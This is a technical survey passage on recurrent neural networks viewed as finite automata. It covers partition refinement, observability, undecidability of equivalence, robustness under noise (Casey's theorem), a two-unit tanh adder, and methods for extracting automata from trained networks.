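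In a ReLU network with n units, each unit's new value is either zero or a linear function of the old state plus a constant. The state space therefore divides into at most 2ⁿ parts, on each of which the whole update is linear plus a constant, and the preimage of a polyhedron is a union of at most 2ⁿ polyhedra. With tanh, the boundaries of the preimage are curved. If the matrix that multiplies the hidden state is invertible, the preimage of a convex region under one tanh update is still connected, but the intersection of several of these curved regions can be disconnected.

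One automaton state can therefore occupy several distant regions of the hidden-state space, even though each output class occupies a single region. A method that counts every connected region as a state may produce redundant states.

### When refinement stops

On the reachable hidden states, refinement stops if and only if the network's language is regular. The reachable future-equivalence groups correspond to the language's Myhill–Nerode classes. If there are m classes, the bound of m − k rounds applies. If there are infinitely many, refinement never stops, because each round produces only finitely many groups. For example, in the network for MAJORITY, which accepts when the 1s outnumber the 0s, Pᵢ has 2i + 2 groups, because i further symbols can change the margin by at most i.

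Refinement on the whole space may never stop, even for the simplest language. Consider a network with one hidden unit and one input symbol, which starts at 0, updates by h' = tanh(2h) and accepts when h > ½. Its state never leaves 0, so it rejects every string, and an automaton with one state describes it completely. But repeated updates make every positive h approach about 0.96, so values below ½ eventually pass it. Values between 0.275 and 0.5 need one symbol, values between 0.141 and 0.275 need two, and smaller values need more. Pᵢ therefore has i + 2 groups, and every round splits off another interval.

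Refining only the reachable states avoids this problem but requires knowing which states are reachable. In practice one can only collect hidden states by running the network on finitely many strings. Even if the states in this sample require no more splits, a longer string may lead to a state that does.

### Exact outputs and linear updates

So far two outputs have counted as the same if they named the same class. Now suppose that the outputs are real numbers and count as the same only if they are exactly equal. The groups then have a simple form if all updates are linear apart from a constant:

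f(h, a) = Vₐh + uₐ,  y = Wh + b.

The constants cancel when we subtract the outputs from two hidden states. After a string w, the difference is WV_w(h − h'), where V_w is the product of the matrices for the symbols of w. Two hidden states are future-equivalent exactly when h − h' lies in

N = the set of all d with WV_wd = 0 for every string w.

N, which control theorists call the unobservable subspace, is the largest subspace of the kernel of W that every Vₐ maps into itself. The future-equivalence groups are the parallel slices h + N. Albertini and Dai Pra's *Recurrent Neural Networks: Identification and Other System Theoretic Properties* gives this result for networks in which all inputs share one matrix V. If states only need to give equal softmax probabilities, the set of vectors d for which all entries of Wd are equal replaces the kernel of W.

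Refinement computes N directly. Let N₀ be the kernel of W, and let Nᵢ₊₁ contain the vectors in Nᵢ that every Vₐ sends into Nᵢ. Each round that changes the subspace lowers its dimension by at least one, so the procedure stops within n rounds. This holds on the whole space and for any language. Thresholding the output removes this guarantee. For example, if the update is h' = h/2 and the network accepts when h > 1, larger starting values stay above 1 for more steps, so there are infinitely many groups.

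In the divisible-by-3 network, W is the row (1, 0, 0), so N₀ is the plane p = 0. The output after a further 1 is r, and requiring r = 0 reduces the plane to the line p = r = 0. The output after 11 is q, and requiring q = 0 leaves only the zero vector. So N = {0}, and every vector in the space is its own class, whereas the thresholded output gave eight classes.

The three reachable vectors form three classes under either criterion. This agreement depends on the network returning to exactly the same vectors. If its accepting state drifted from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0), comparing exact outputs would add a new state, but applying the threshold would not.

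### Observability in nonlinear networks

A network is observable if no two distinct hidden states are future-equivalent under exact outputs. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a condition for this in networks of the form

f(h, x) = σ(Vh + Ux),  y = Wh,

where x is the input vector, U is the input matrix and σ acts on each unit separately. They make three assumptions:

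- The input x can be any real vector.
- No row of U is zero, and no two rows are equal or opposite.
- The constant function and any finite collection of functions σ(αt + β) of t are linearly independent, provided that every α is nonzero and no two pairs (α, β) are equal or opposite.

The last assumption holds for tanh. It fails for ReLU, since ReLU(2t) = 2ReLU(t).

Under these assumptions, the network is observable exactly when both of the following hold:

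- No nonzero vector d satisfies Vd = 0 and Wd = 0.
- No nonempty set of units has zero weights to the readout and to every unit outside the set.

A coordinate subspace is one spanned by the axes of some of the units. The second condition rules out any nonzero coordinate subspace that V maps into itself and W maps to zero. The theorem also identifies the future-equivalence groups of a network that is not observable. Let O be the largest coordinate subspace that V maps into itself and W maps to zero. Two hidden states are future-equivalent exactly when their difference d satisfies Wd = 0 and Vd lies in O.

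Coordinate subspaces matter because σ acts on each unit separately. Two vectors that agree on a unit before σ is applied still agree on it afterwards, but if they agree only on the sum of two units, their sums will usually differ afterwards. For example, let V be the 2 by 2 identity matrix and W = (1, 1). With linear updates, the output depends only on the sum of the two units, so N consists of the multiples of (1, −1). With tanh and suitable inputs, the same matrices give an observable network. Nonlinearity thus tends to make hidden states easier to distinguish.

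The second condition is easy to check. Albertini and Dai Pra's algorithm starts with the units that the readout uses, adds every unit that feeds one of them, and repeats this at most n times. The condition holds if the final set contains every unit.

A network that reads symbols from a finite alphabet receives only finitely many input vectors, so it doesn't meet the first assumption. Albertini and Dai Pra note that hidden states whose difference satisfies the equations above are future-equivalent in any network of this form, so the two conditions remain necessary. But they no longer suffice, because fewer inputs are available to separate states.

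Albertini and Sontag's example of a network without input shows how they can fail. With suitable numbers, it becomes a tanh network with

V = diag(1.099, 1.373),  W = (0.8, −0.5),

where diag denotes a matrix with these entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. V is invertible and the readout uses both units, so both conditions hold. Yet the state (0.5, 0.8) maps to itself, up to rounding of the weights, and gives the output 0 for ever, exactly as (0, 0) does. A network whose only symbol has an all-zero encoding behaves in this way.

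Suppose a network is observable, meaning that the symbols it reads can distinguish all its hidden states. If exact outputs are compared, every reachable vector is a separate class, so a finite automaton can reproduce the outputs only if the network reaches finitely many vectors. If only the argmax of each output is compared, infinitely many of these classes can merge into one.

### A numerical test for regularity

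A trained network's language may not be regular, even if the intended language was. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) used partition refinement to test whether it was. Their networks had 17 trainable parameters, with two tanh units, a separate set of weights for each of the symbols 0 and 1, and a linear threshold for acceptance. They trained the networks on seven small sets of accepted and rejected strings that Tomita had published in 1982. The second set, for example, has 15 strings for the language of repetitions of the string 10.

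Both units stay between −1 and 1, so the hidden states lie in a square. Blair and Pollack covered the square with a grid and rounded every update to the nearest grid point. They then found the grid points that the network could reach from its start state, divided them into accepting and rejecting groups, and refined these groups until none split further.

A finite grid always gives a finite automaton, so obtaining one doesn't show that the network's language is regular. The experiment therefore compared a grid of 200 by 200 points with one of 500 by 500. As the grid becomes finer, the number of states should settle at a fixed value if the language is regular and keep growing if it is not.

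| Network | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| N4, early in training | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| N4, later | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| N6, early in training | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| N6, later | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All seven networks classified their training strings correctly, but by this test N2, N3 and N7 had learned non-regular languages. This was still true after 10,000 passes through the training data. Blair and Pollack attribute this to the sparse training sets, which can be easier for a small network to fit with a non-regular language.

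The change to a regular language can be abrupt. After 371 passes, N4 had learned its training set, but refinement on the fine grid produced 2,564 states. After one more pass, in which the weights moved a total distance of only 0.004, refinement ended with Tomita's four-state automaton.

N5 is harder to interpret. The fall from 21 states to 7 suggests a regular language that the coarse grid could not reveal. N5's hidden states formed no visible clusters, so a clustering method would have had little structure to use. Refinement merges all grid points with the same future behaviour, so none of the seven states is redundant for the rounded network. Tomita's automaton has only four states, so the rounded network must accept a different language.

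Even before refinement stops, it can show how the network classifies some strings. At an intermediate stage, some groups lead to several groups on the same symbol, which gives a nondeterministic automaton. If every path for a string ends in a rejecting group, the network must reject that string. For N2, one round showed that the network rejects all strings ending in 1. A second round showed that it accepts every nonempty repetition of 10 and rejects every string ending in 110.

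Blair and Pollack present the test as strong evidence, not as proof. Rounding changes the network's path through the square, and the results from two grids don't guarantee the result from a third. The method is also practical only for networks with few hidden units, because a grid with 200 points per unit has 40,000 points for two units and about 10²³ for ten.

### Comparing a network with an automaton

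No algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network with unlimited precision accepts the same strings as a given automaton. This follows from Bollig's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts any string at all, because an equivalence algorithm could answer that question by comparing the network with a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The theorem covers networks with a single layer of ReLU units, rational weights, a finite alphabet and a sigmoid output compared with ½.

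The same theorem implies that, even before any refinement, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether the accepting region contains a reachable state. Deciding whether a group contains any vector at all, reachable or not, is much easier. In a ReLU network, each group after finitely many rounds is a finite union of polyhedra, and linear programming can check whether each one is empty.

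Bollig's proof shows that ReLU networks can imitate probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton keeps a probability for each of its states and multiplies this list by a matrix for each symbol it reads. It accepts a string if the total probability of its final states passes a threshold. Whether it accepts at least one string is undecidable. Because the automaton's updates are linear, the comparison is undecidable with thresholded outputs even without a nonlinear update.

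If outputs are exact, it is decidable whether two linear networks agree on every string. The test joins their hidden states into one vector and takes the difference between their outputs as the new output. The two networks agree on every string exactly when the combined network's start state lies in its unobservable subspace, which refinement computes in at most as many rounds as the combined network has units.

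Even with exact outputs, no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent ReLU networks give every string the same probability. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* for single-layer networks with rational weights and a softmax readout that predicts the next symbol or the end of the string. A string's probability is the product of the predicted probabilities of its symbols and its end.

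The proof uses a network that simulates one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, for each input symbol. This is possible because the digits of a single rational number can store a string of any length. The alphabet has one letter, a. The logit for "a" is always 0, and the logit for "end" is 0 until the machine halts, when it becomes 1. If the machine never halts, both options always have probability ½, so a string of n letters has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Checking whether the network has this distribution would therefore reveal whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can determine in general. A network with no hidden units can produce the same distribution, so no algorithm can find the smallest number of hidden units in an equivalent network either.

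*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extends the argument to automata. A probabilistic automaton with one state also gives a string of n letters the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network matches a given probabilistic automaton. No algorithm can compute any distance between the two either, because a distance of zero would mean they match. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for sigmoid and tanh units.

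Weaker questions have algorithms, but some are slow. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking agreement on all strings up to a given length is EXP-hard for ReLU networks, which means it takes exponential time in the worst case. The time is measured relative to the number of digits in the length limit, so a problem that is short to write down can take an enormous number of steps.

If the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 for both the network and the automaton, an algorithm can also decide whether any string's probability differs between them by more than a chosen amount c. It lists strings until those listed have a total probability of at least 1 − c in both models. No remaining string's probability can then differ by more than c.

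With a length limit, this approximate comparison is NP-hard, even for networks whose numbers have only a few bits. But we can infer little about recurrent networks from the proof, because the network it uses ignores its input and all the difficulty comes from a nondeterministic probabilistic automaton that encodes a logical formula. By contrast, Chen and colleagues report that two deterministic weighted automata can be compared in time proportional to the cube of their total number of states.

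The undecidability proofs do not apply to networks with a fixed number of bits. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a recurrent model with B bits of internal state has at most 2ᴮ configurations and recognises only regular languages. In this sense, the networks N2, N3 and N7 also recognised regular languages when they ran on a computer, and only their idealised versions with real numbers recognise non-regular ones.

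Refinement can then compare such a network with an m-state automaton by treating both as parts of one machine with at most 2ᴮ + m states. If the two disagree on any string, the bound on rounds implies that they disagree on one of length at most 2ᴮ + m − 2. For a network with 100 units of 32 bits, B is 3,200, so no one could test every string up to that length.

The test becomes practical if we know that the minimal automaton for the network's language has at most M states, because M can then replace 2ᴮ. With M = m = 10 and two symbols, testing all 524,287 strings of length 18 or less is enough. If no such M is known, the network and the automaton could agree on all these strings and still disagree on a longer one.

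## Checking that regions hold up over long inputs and under noise

Testing a network on strings up to some length cannot rule out an error on a longer one, but a geometric argument sometimes can. Give each automaton state q a region R_q of the hidden-state space, so that no two regions overlap. The network matches the automaton on every string if

- h₀ lies in the region of the start state,
- the readout gives the correct output everywhere in each region, and
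- for every state q and symbol a, the update f(·, a) maps all of R_q into the region of the successor state δ(q, a).

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* uses these conditions to define when a recurrent network behaves as a finite-state machine. The regions don't have to cover the whole space. Checking each state once with each symbol is enough for strings of any length, because every step starts in a region already checked.

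This argument assumes exact arithmetic. If each step can shift the hidden state by up to ε, the third condition must require that, for every h in R_q, all points within ε of f(h, a) lie in the successor state's region. The hidden state then stays in the correct region however long the input is, for any errors of at most ε per step.

### Errors that accumulate and errors that fade

The network that counts 1s in threes meets the conditions with no margin. Its regions are the three cells in which exactly one coordinate is above ½. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 rotates its coordinates, which maps each cell exactly onto the next. Neither operation shrinks errors. If each step lowers the largest coordinate by 0.001, it falls from 1 to ½ after 500 steps, and the network starts rejecting strings it should accept. Independent random errors of about that size partly cancel,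 but they typically still push the state across the boundary after some hundreds of thousands of steps.

A saturating unit can shrink errors. Suppose a unit with the update h' = tanh(2h) has to store a yes or a no while the network reads a symbol that should change nothing. Let "yes" be the region h ≥ ½ and "no" the region h ≤ −½. The update sends ½ to 0.76 and larger values higher still, so the "yes" region has a margin of 0.26, and by symmetry so does "no". Near the stable value of about 0.96, each step shrinks an error to about a sixth of its size, so a small error of size e at every step adds up to at most about 1.2e.

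Trained networks can seem stable on short strings when they are not. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with two recurrent units on an automaton with states A, B, C and D. Reading b moves the automaton to the next state, while reading a leaves the state unchanged and outputs a symbol identifying it. The network perfectly learned the training strings, which had at most five a's in a row. But when it read a repeatedly, its hidden states had only two stable resting points, one for A and one for D.

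The network's hidden states for B and C were close to the border between the two basins of attraction, the sets of states that end up at one resting point or the other. Near this border, the hidden state first moves towards a saddle point, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, and then takes several steps to move away. Because this movement is slow, the network was still correct after b and eight a's, and after bb and ten a's. With more a's, the hidden states drifted towards the resting points for D and A. A network with three recurrent units developed four resting points and did not have this problem.

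A larger example failed in the same way. The automaton had seven states, each with a loop on a, and the network had six recurrent units. Three of the loops were stable. The other four broke down after 5, 8, 27 and 40 repetitions of a, and the hidden states eventually settled at a point that did not correspond to any state of the automaton. Tiňo and colleagues point out that one can extract the correct automaton from such a network by using only short strings, even though the network does not follow it on long ones.

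### Loops and attractors

If the automaton stays in state q on reading a, then reading a maps the future-equivalence group of q into itself, so the group is invariant. But the group need not contain an attractor, a set that draws in all hidden states near it. In the threes network, for example, reading a 0 keeps every hidden state in its group but moves none of them closer together.

Tiňo and colleagues prove that an attractor exists if the group contains an open set B and reading a maps B and its boundary into B. They also prove that if the group's hidden states come arbitrarily close to a suitable corner of the unit cube after reading a, then making the weights large enough creates an attracting fixed point near that corner. In their experiments, every stable loop had an attracting fixed point, and stable cycles had attracting periodic orbits, such as an orbit of period five for a cycle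 through five states.

Without noise, a future-equivalence group may have no room for error. It is the set of hidden states that pass infinitely many tests, one for each possible continuation. Even if each test has some error size too small to change its result, there may be no error size that is safe for all of them.

### Casey's theorem

Requiring a network to work under noise rules out such cases. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network which recognises a regular language robustly must organise its hidden-state space like the minimal automaton. The assumptions are:

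- At the start and after every step, noise may shift the hidden state in any direction by up to some fixed ε > 0.
- The accepting and the rejecting hidden states form two disjoint closed sets, meaning sets that include their own boundaries. Hidden states between the two sets count as neither.
- The network classifies every string correctly, whatever the noise does within its limit.

Each state of the minimal automaton therefore has its own closed region with a nonempty interior, and these regions are disjoint. Every loop in the automaton also has an attractor.

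For each automaton state q, let R_q contain every hidden state that the network could be in, under some permitted noise, after reading some string that leads the automaton to q. Add the boundary points to make R_q closed.

The regions R_q and R_q' cannot overlap if q and q' are different states. Suppose they shared a hidden state h. The automaton is minimal, so some string w is accepted from one of the two states, say q, and rejected from the other. When the automaton is in q, the network can be in hidden states arbitrarily close to h. Reading w from any of these, without further noise, must end in the accepting set. Since f is continuous and the accepting set is closed, reading w from h must end there too. The same reasoning with q' puts the result in the rejecting set, which is impossible because the two sets are disjoint.

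If the network can be in state h when the automaton is in q, then after it reads a, noise can put it anywhere within ε of f(h, a). The region of δ(q, a) must contain all these points, which is the margin condition from the start of this section. When δ(q, a) = q, the condition means that reading a maps R_q into its own interior, and this guarantees an attractor.

The argument also shows that a robust network with bounded hidden states can recognise only regular languages, because every region contains a ball of radius ε and only finitely many disjoint balls of that size fit into a bounded space. Recognising MAJORITY, for instance, would require infinitely many separate regions, so for any ε, some would be too small to contain such a ball. Casey included this result as a corollary in 1996, but the proof relied on more than the theorem had stated. In *Correction to Proof* (1998), Casey restated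 the theorem more generally and repaired the proof. Maass and Orponen extended the result to a much broader class of noisy machines in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*.

Margins protect a network indefinitely against rounding errors, which are bounded, but not against Gaussian noise, which is usually small but occasionally produces a shift of any size. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that under such noise a recurrent network cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0, although it only has to be right with a fixed probability above ½. For any two starting hidden states, each noisy step makes the resulting probability distributions over the next hidden state more alike by at least a constant factor, so after enough steps the network has lost almost all information about where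 it began. It can therefore recognise only languages in which the last few symbols decide whether any sufficiently long string is accepted, which excludes parity.

### A stable network for any DFA

Every regular language has a network that recognises it robustly under bounded noise. Omlin and Giles show how to build a stable network from any DFA in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. The network has one sigmoid unit for each automaton state and another unit for the output. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and all other state units close to 0.

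Every weight is H, −H or 0, where H is a positive number, and every bias is −H/2. When the network reads a, unit i receives H times the signal of each unit whose state leads to qᵢ on a. If a takes the automaton out of qᵢ, unit i also receives −H times its own signal. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a unit that should switch on has a value of about σ(H/2), and one that should stay off about σ(−H/2). For H = 6 these are 0.95 and 0.05.

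The low signals are not exactly 0, so they can build up. Let D be the largest number of states that lead to the same state on the same symbol. In the worst case, a unit that should stay off receives D low signals at once, and the upper limit x on low signals changes at each step by

x → σ(HDx − H/2).

If H is too small, x rises until the low signals are no longer low. If H is large enough, x settles at a small stable value. The lower limit y on the high signal follows

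y → σ(H(y − x) − H/2),

and it must settle at a high value. The stability theorem requires both of these stable values to exist, and adds inequalities that keep each unit's input on the correct side of the unstable value between low and high. Solving the equations numerically gives a minimum H of about 6.0 for D = 1, 7.2 for D = 2, 9.1 for D = 4 and 11.5 for D = 10. The required weights thus depend mainly on how many transitions converge on one state, not on the number of states. The output unit is an exception, because it receives signals from all state units, so in the worst case a large automaton needs smaller low signals and a larger H.

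These are worst-case values, and actual networks often need less. Omlin and Giles built a network from a random DFA with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Its accuracy rose sharply as H went from 5 to 6, and it made no errors once H exceeded 6.3.

### Kolen's objection

An extracted automaton may reflect the extraction method more than the network. Kolen argues this in *Fool's Gold* with two examples. One is a network with three tanh units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. The distance between them grew exponentially until it could grow no further. After one step they were still close together, but by the seventh they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole set of hidden states that the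 network visits in the long run.

If an extraction method treats the ball as one state, that state will lead to different outputs for the same input. The extracted machine therefore looks nondeterministic, although the network is deterministic. With smaller balls, the outputs still diverge, but later in the input.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel, observed at regular intervals. An observer who records only "left" or "right" gets alternating runs of nearly equal length. The runs from wheels of many speeds form a context-free language, and the context-free languages include some that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the runs form a more complex language that is not context-free. The motion is the same in both cases, so the complexity comes from the observer's partition.

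The wheel example is weaker as an argument about a single trained network. The unbounded languages arise only from pooling many wheels, since one wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs when the observer uses two regions. In a trained recogniser, the readout also fixes the initial partition. Kolen counts two states as the same if they are future-equivalent, which leaves the observer no choice in how to subdivide the output regions. The objection applies to methods that group nearby hidden states and assume they behave alike.

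Casey's theorem does not cover Kolen's three-unit network, because errors of 0.01 can change its output within seven steps. In the networks that the theorem does cover, nearby hidden states may still move apart, even chaotically, as long as they stay inside the region of the correct automaton state. The theorem also supports extracting automata from these networks. Disjoint closed regions in a bounded space have gaps between them, so if a grid's cubes are small enough, no cube touches two regions. As Tiňo and colleagues note, Casey used this to show that the grid-based extraction method of Giles and colleagues is consistent. But the theorem does not give the cube size needed for a particular network whose margin is unknown.

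Casey's theorem does not cover every trained network. Blair and Pollack's networks N2, N3 and N7 appeared to have learned non-regular languages, and if so, they cannot have been robust, by Casey's corollary. Blair and Pollack's grid test is also a limited test of robustness, since rounding to the 200 by 200 grid shifts a hidden state by at most 0.007. A network that yields the same automaton on both grids has withstood two patterns of error, whereas Casey's theorem assumes that it withstands all patterns up to some size. Adding noise during training can help produce stable clusters, according to *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020).

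### A binary adder with two tanh units

For a small enough network, one can prove that the margins exist. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) does this for a network that adds two binary numbers. The network reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest, and outputs one bit of the sum after each pair. Let S be the number of 1s in the current pair and c the carry from the previous one. The correct output is the remainder when S + c is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 if S + c is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. To add 9 and 5, the network reads 11, 00, 01, 10 and 00 and should output 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which is 14 in binary when read from right to left.

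The proof covers a network with hidden state (h₁, h₂) and simple weights:

h₁' = tanh(0.25S − 0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂ − 0.7)
h₂' = tanh(−2.25S + 3.5h₁ + 2.1875h₂ + 3.5)
Y = 4h₁ + h₂ + 1.

The output is 1 if Y is positive and 0 if it is negative. The recurrent weights of h₂ are −8.75 times those of h₁, so the old hidden state affects the new one only through the number Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂:

h₁' = tanh(0.25S + Z − 0.7),  h₂' = tanh(−2.25S − 8.75Z + 3.5).

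Z carries the memory. Anselmi assigns carry 0 to the interval I₀ = [−0.058, 0.015] and carry 1 to I₁ = [0.21, 0.283]. The proof has six cases, one for each interval and value of S. In each case, the new Z and Y are combinations of increasing and decreasing functions of the old Z, so their extreme values may lie inside the interval as well as at its ends. Anselmi checks both and obtains these bounds:

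| Old Z in | S | New Z | New Y | New carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I₀ | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | below −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| I₀ | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | above 0.068 | 0 | 1 |
| I₀ | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | below −0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| I₁ | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | above 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| I₁ | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | below −0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| I₁ | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | above 0.046 | 1 | 1 |

Every new Z lies strictly inside the correct interval, and every Y has the correct sign. A network that starts at (0, 0) has Z = 0, which is in I₀, so it adds numbers of any length without error.

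The table also shows how much noise the adder tolerates. The smallest distance from a new Z to the end of its interval is 0.005, in the third row. An error of up to 0.007 in each unit changes Z by at most 0.65 × 0.007 = 0.0046 and Y by at most 5 × 0.007 = 0.035, so it cannot change the carry or the output. The adder therefore stays correct on inputs of any length, even with such errors at every step. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are tens of thousands of times smaller.

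A network can be correct on every input without having a margin. Anselmi also describes a three-unit adder that makes no errors in exact arithmetic and stores the carry in the sign of h₁. When S = 1, its update is h₁' = tanh(h₁), which preserves the sign but moves h₁ closer to 0. After t such steps h₁ is about √(3/(2t)), or roughly 0.1 after 150 steps and 0.01 after 15,000. A long enough run of these inputs therefore brings h₁ so close to 0 that even very small noise can flip the carry.

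### How the adder was trained

Anselmi simplified the two-unit weights by hand from those of a trained network. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the softmax readout gives to the correct bit. It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the weights even when every answer is right. Anselmi's loss instead has a "dead zone":

- −log p if p is below 0.90,
- 0 if p is between 0.90 and 0.98,
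- −log(1 − p + 10⁻⁷) if p is above 0.98.

The last part penalises overconfidence and so discourages very large weights. When Anselmi trained on all 256 sums of two numbers with up to four bits, the loss reached zero after 8,717 passes through the data. With only the 16 sums of two numbers with up to two bits, reaching zero loss took 302,834 passes and a modified optimiser.

In both runs the loss fell to zero within a single pass, which Anselmi interprets as a phase transition in the network's dynamics. A simpler explanation is that the final drop may mean only that one output bit crossed the loss function's threshold, since a bit's loss jumps from 0.105 to 0 when p reaches 0.90. Written without unnecessary leading zeros, but with one extra bit each for the final carry, the 16 sums have 44 output bits in total. A single bit with p just below 0.90 then adds 0.105/44 = 0.0024 to the average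 loss, and the last value before the drop to zero was 0.002398.

The trained networks made no errors on any sum of numbers with up to 14 bits, or on long random sequences, but the proof applies only to the simplified weights and to weights close enough to them. Anselmi argues that training reliably finds such solutions because they form an open set, meaning that small enough changes to the weights don't cause errors. This conclusion about training doesn't follow, because an open set can be tiny and gradient descent may rarely reach it.

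### Two output regions, four states

The readout line Y = 0 divides the square of hidden states into two regions, one for each value of the sum bit. It does not separate the carries. A Moore machine for this task needs four states, one for each combination of carry and output, and two of these share each output. The following hidden states are reachable from (0, 0):

| Carry, output | Input pairs read | Hidden state | Y | Z | Next on S = 0, 1, 2 |
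|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 00 | (−0.60, 1.00) | −0.42 | −0.01 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 01 | (−0.42, 0.85) | 0.16 | −0.04 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 11 | (−0.20, −0.76) | −0.55 | 0.27 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 11, 11 | (0.07, −1.00) | 0.28 | 0.22 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |

The hidden states after 00 and after 11 both output 0. If the next input pair is 00, the network outputs 0 from the first state and 1 from the second, because only the second has a carry to add. Partition refinement starts by grouping the four states by output, and one round then splits each group by carry, so no two states can merge.

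The two states with carry 0 have the same successors, as do the two with carry 1. The states in each pair are separate only because a Moore machine attaches its output to the state. A Mealy machine attaches outputs to transitions, so it needs only two states for addition, one for each carry.

In the hidden-state space, the carries occupy two strips, Z in I₀ and Z in I₁, which cross the readout line at an angle. One can find them by computing the network's output after one more pair with S = 1, which should be 1 if the carry is 0 and 0 if the carry is 1. Over the whole square, the output is 1 when Z lies between −0.088 and 0.103, and also when Z exceeds 0.448. The strip I₀ lies within the first of these ranges, and the adder never enters the part of the square where Z exceeds 0.448.

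## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Anselmi found the adder's two strips by analysing two units with hand-simplified weights. That kind of analysis is impractical for a trained network with hundreds of units. Extraction methods instead run the network on sample strings, group the hidden states it reaches, and make each group a state of an automaton.

### The common procedure

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the core of the procedure in 1991. Most later methods follow roughly the same steps:

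1. Run the network on a sample of strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded hidden states into groups.
3. Make each group a state of the automaton. Its output is the network's output in that group, and its successor on a symbol is the group that the network enters after reading that symbol.
4. Resolve conflicts, which arise when members of one group have different outputs or move to different groups on the same symbol.
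5. Minimise the automaton by merging redundant states.
6. Test it on strings outside the sample, including longer ones.

The methods differ mainly in how they group hidden states and handle conflicts. Minimisation does not change the automaton's answer for any string, so it cannot repair a bad grouping.

The final test can measure the automaton's accuracy (its agreement with the intended language) or its fidelity (its agreement with the network). The two can differ widely, and the early papers mainly report accuracy.

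### Groups that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose a network recognises the strings without bb, and we run it on every string of up to three symbols. If we put all accepting hidden states into one group, the group's transitions on b conflict. Six strings of at most two symbols lead into this group. After a further b, the network is in an accepting hidden state for four of them and a rejecting one for the other two, b and ab.

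A common remedy is to keep only the most frequent transition. Here, that produces an automaton that stays in its accepting state on both symbols, so it accepts every string. It classifies 11 of the 15 strings in the sample correctly, but only 1.7% of the strings of length 20. The conflict was a sign that the group contained two automaton states.

Groups that are too fine can leave transitions unknown. Smaller groups have fewer observations each, so the sample more often lacks an example of what follows a given symbol. In the extreme case, the automaton memorises the sample and cannot classify any other string. Giving every distinct hidden vector its own group avoids conflicts, and minimisation can then merge redundant states, such as (0, 0) and (2, 1) in the parity network, but only if all the transitions are known.

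### Equal grid cells

The oldest method divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of N units into qᴺ cells. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, start in the cell that contains the initial hidden state h₀ and search outwards, one symbol at a time, until they find no new cells. The first hidden state to enter a cell represents the whole cell, and the search follows transitions only from that state. In an example with two units and q = 3, the search visits six of the nine cells, and minimisation reduces the resulting six-state automaton to the four-state automaton for strings without 000.

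This search represents each cell by a single vector, so it never finds conflicting transitions. If a cell covers two automaton states, it gets the transitions of whichever vector the search reached first. The search doesn't detect this error, and its result can depend on the search order. Omlin and Giles therefore check the automaton against the training strings. They increase q from 2 and stop at the first automaton that classifies all of these strings correctly. In their experiments, this was always the smallest such automaton.

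They tested this rule on a random language with a 10-state automaton, training 25 eight-unit networks on each of several training sets. The table gives the average error rates measured against the intended language. "Other automata" are those extracted with larger values of q that also fitted the training strings.

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Networks | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
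|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 1 to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 1 to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automaton was almost perfect even where the networks were not. This makes it useful for learning the language but less accurate as a description of the networks, since the automata and the networks must have disagreed on about 4.6% of the longest strings.

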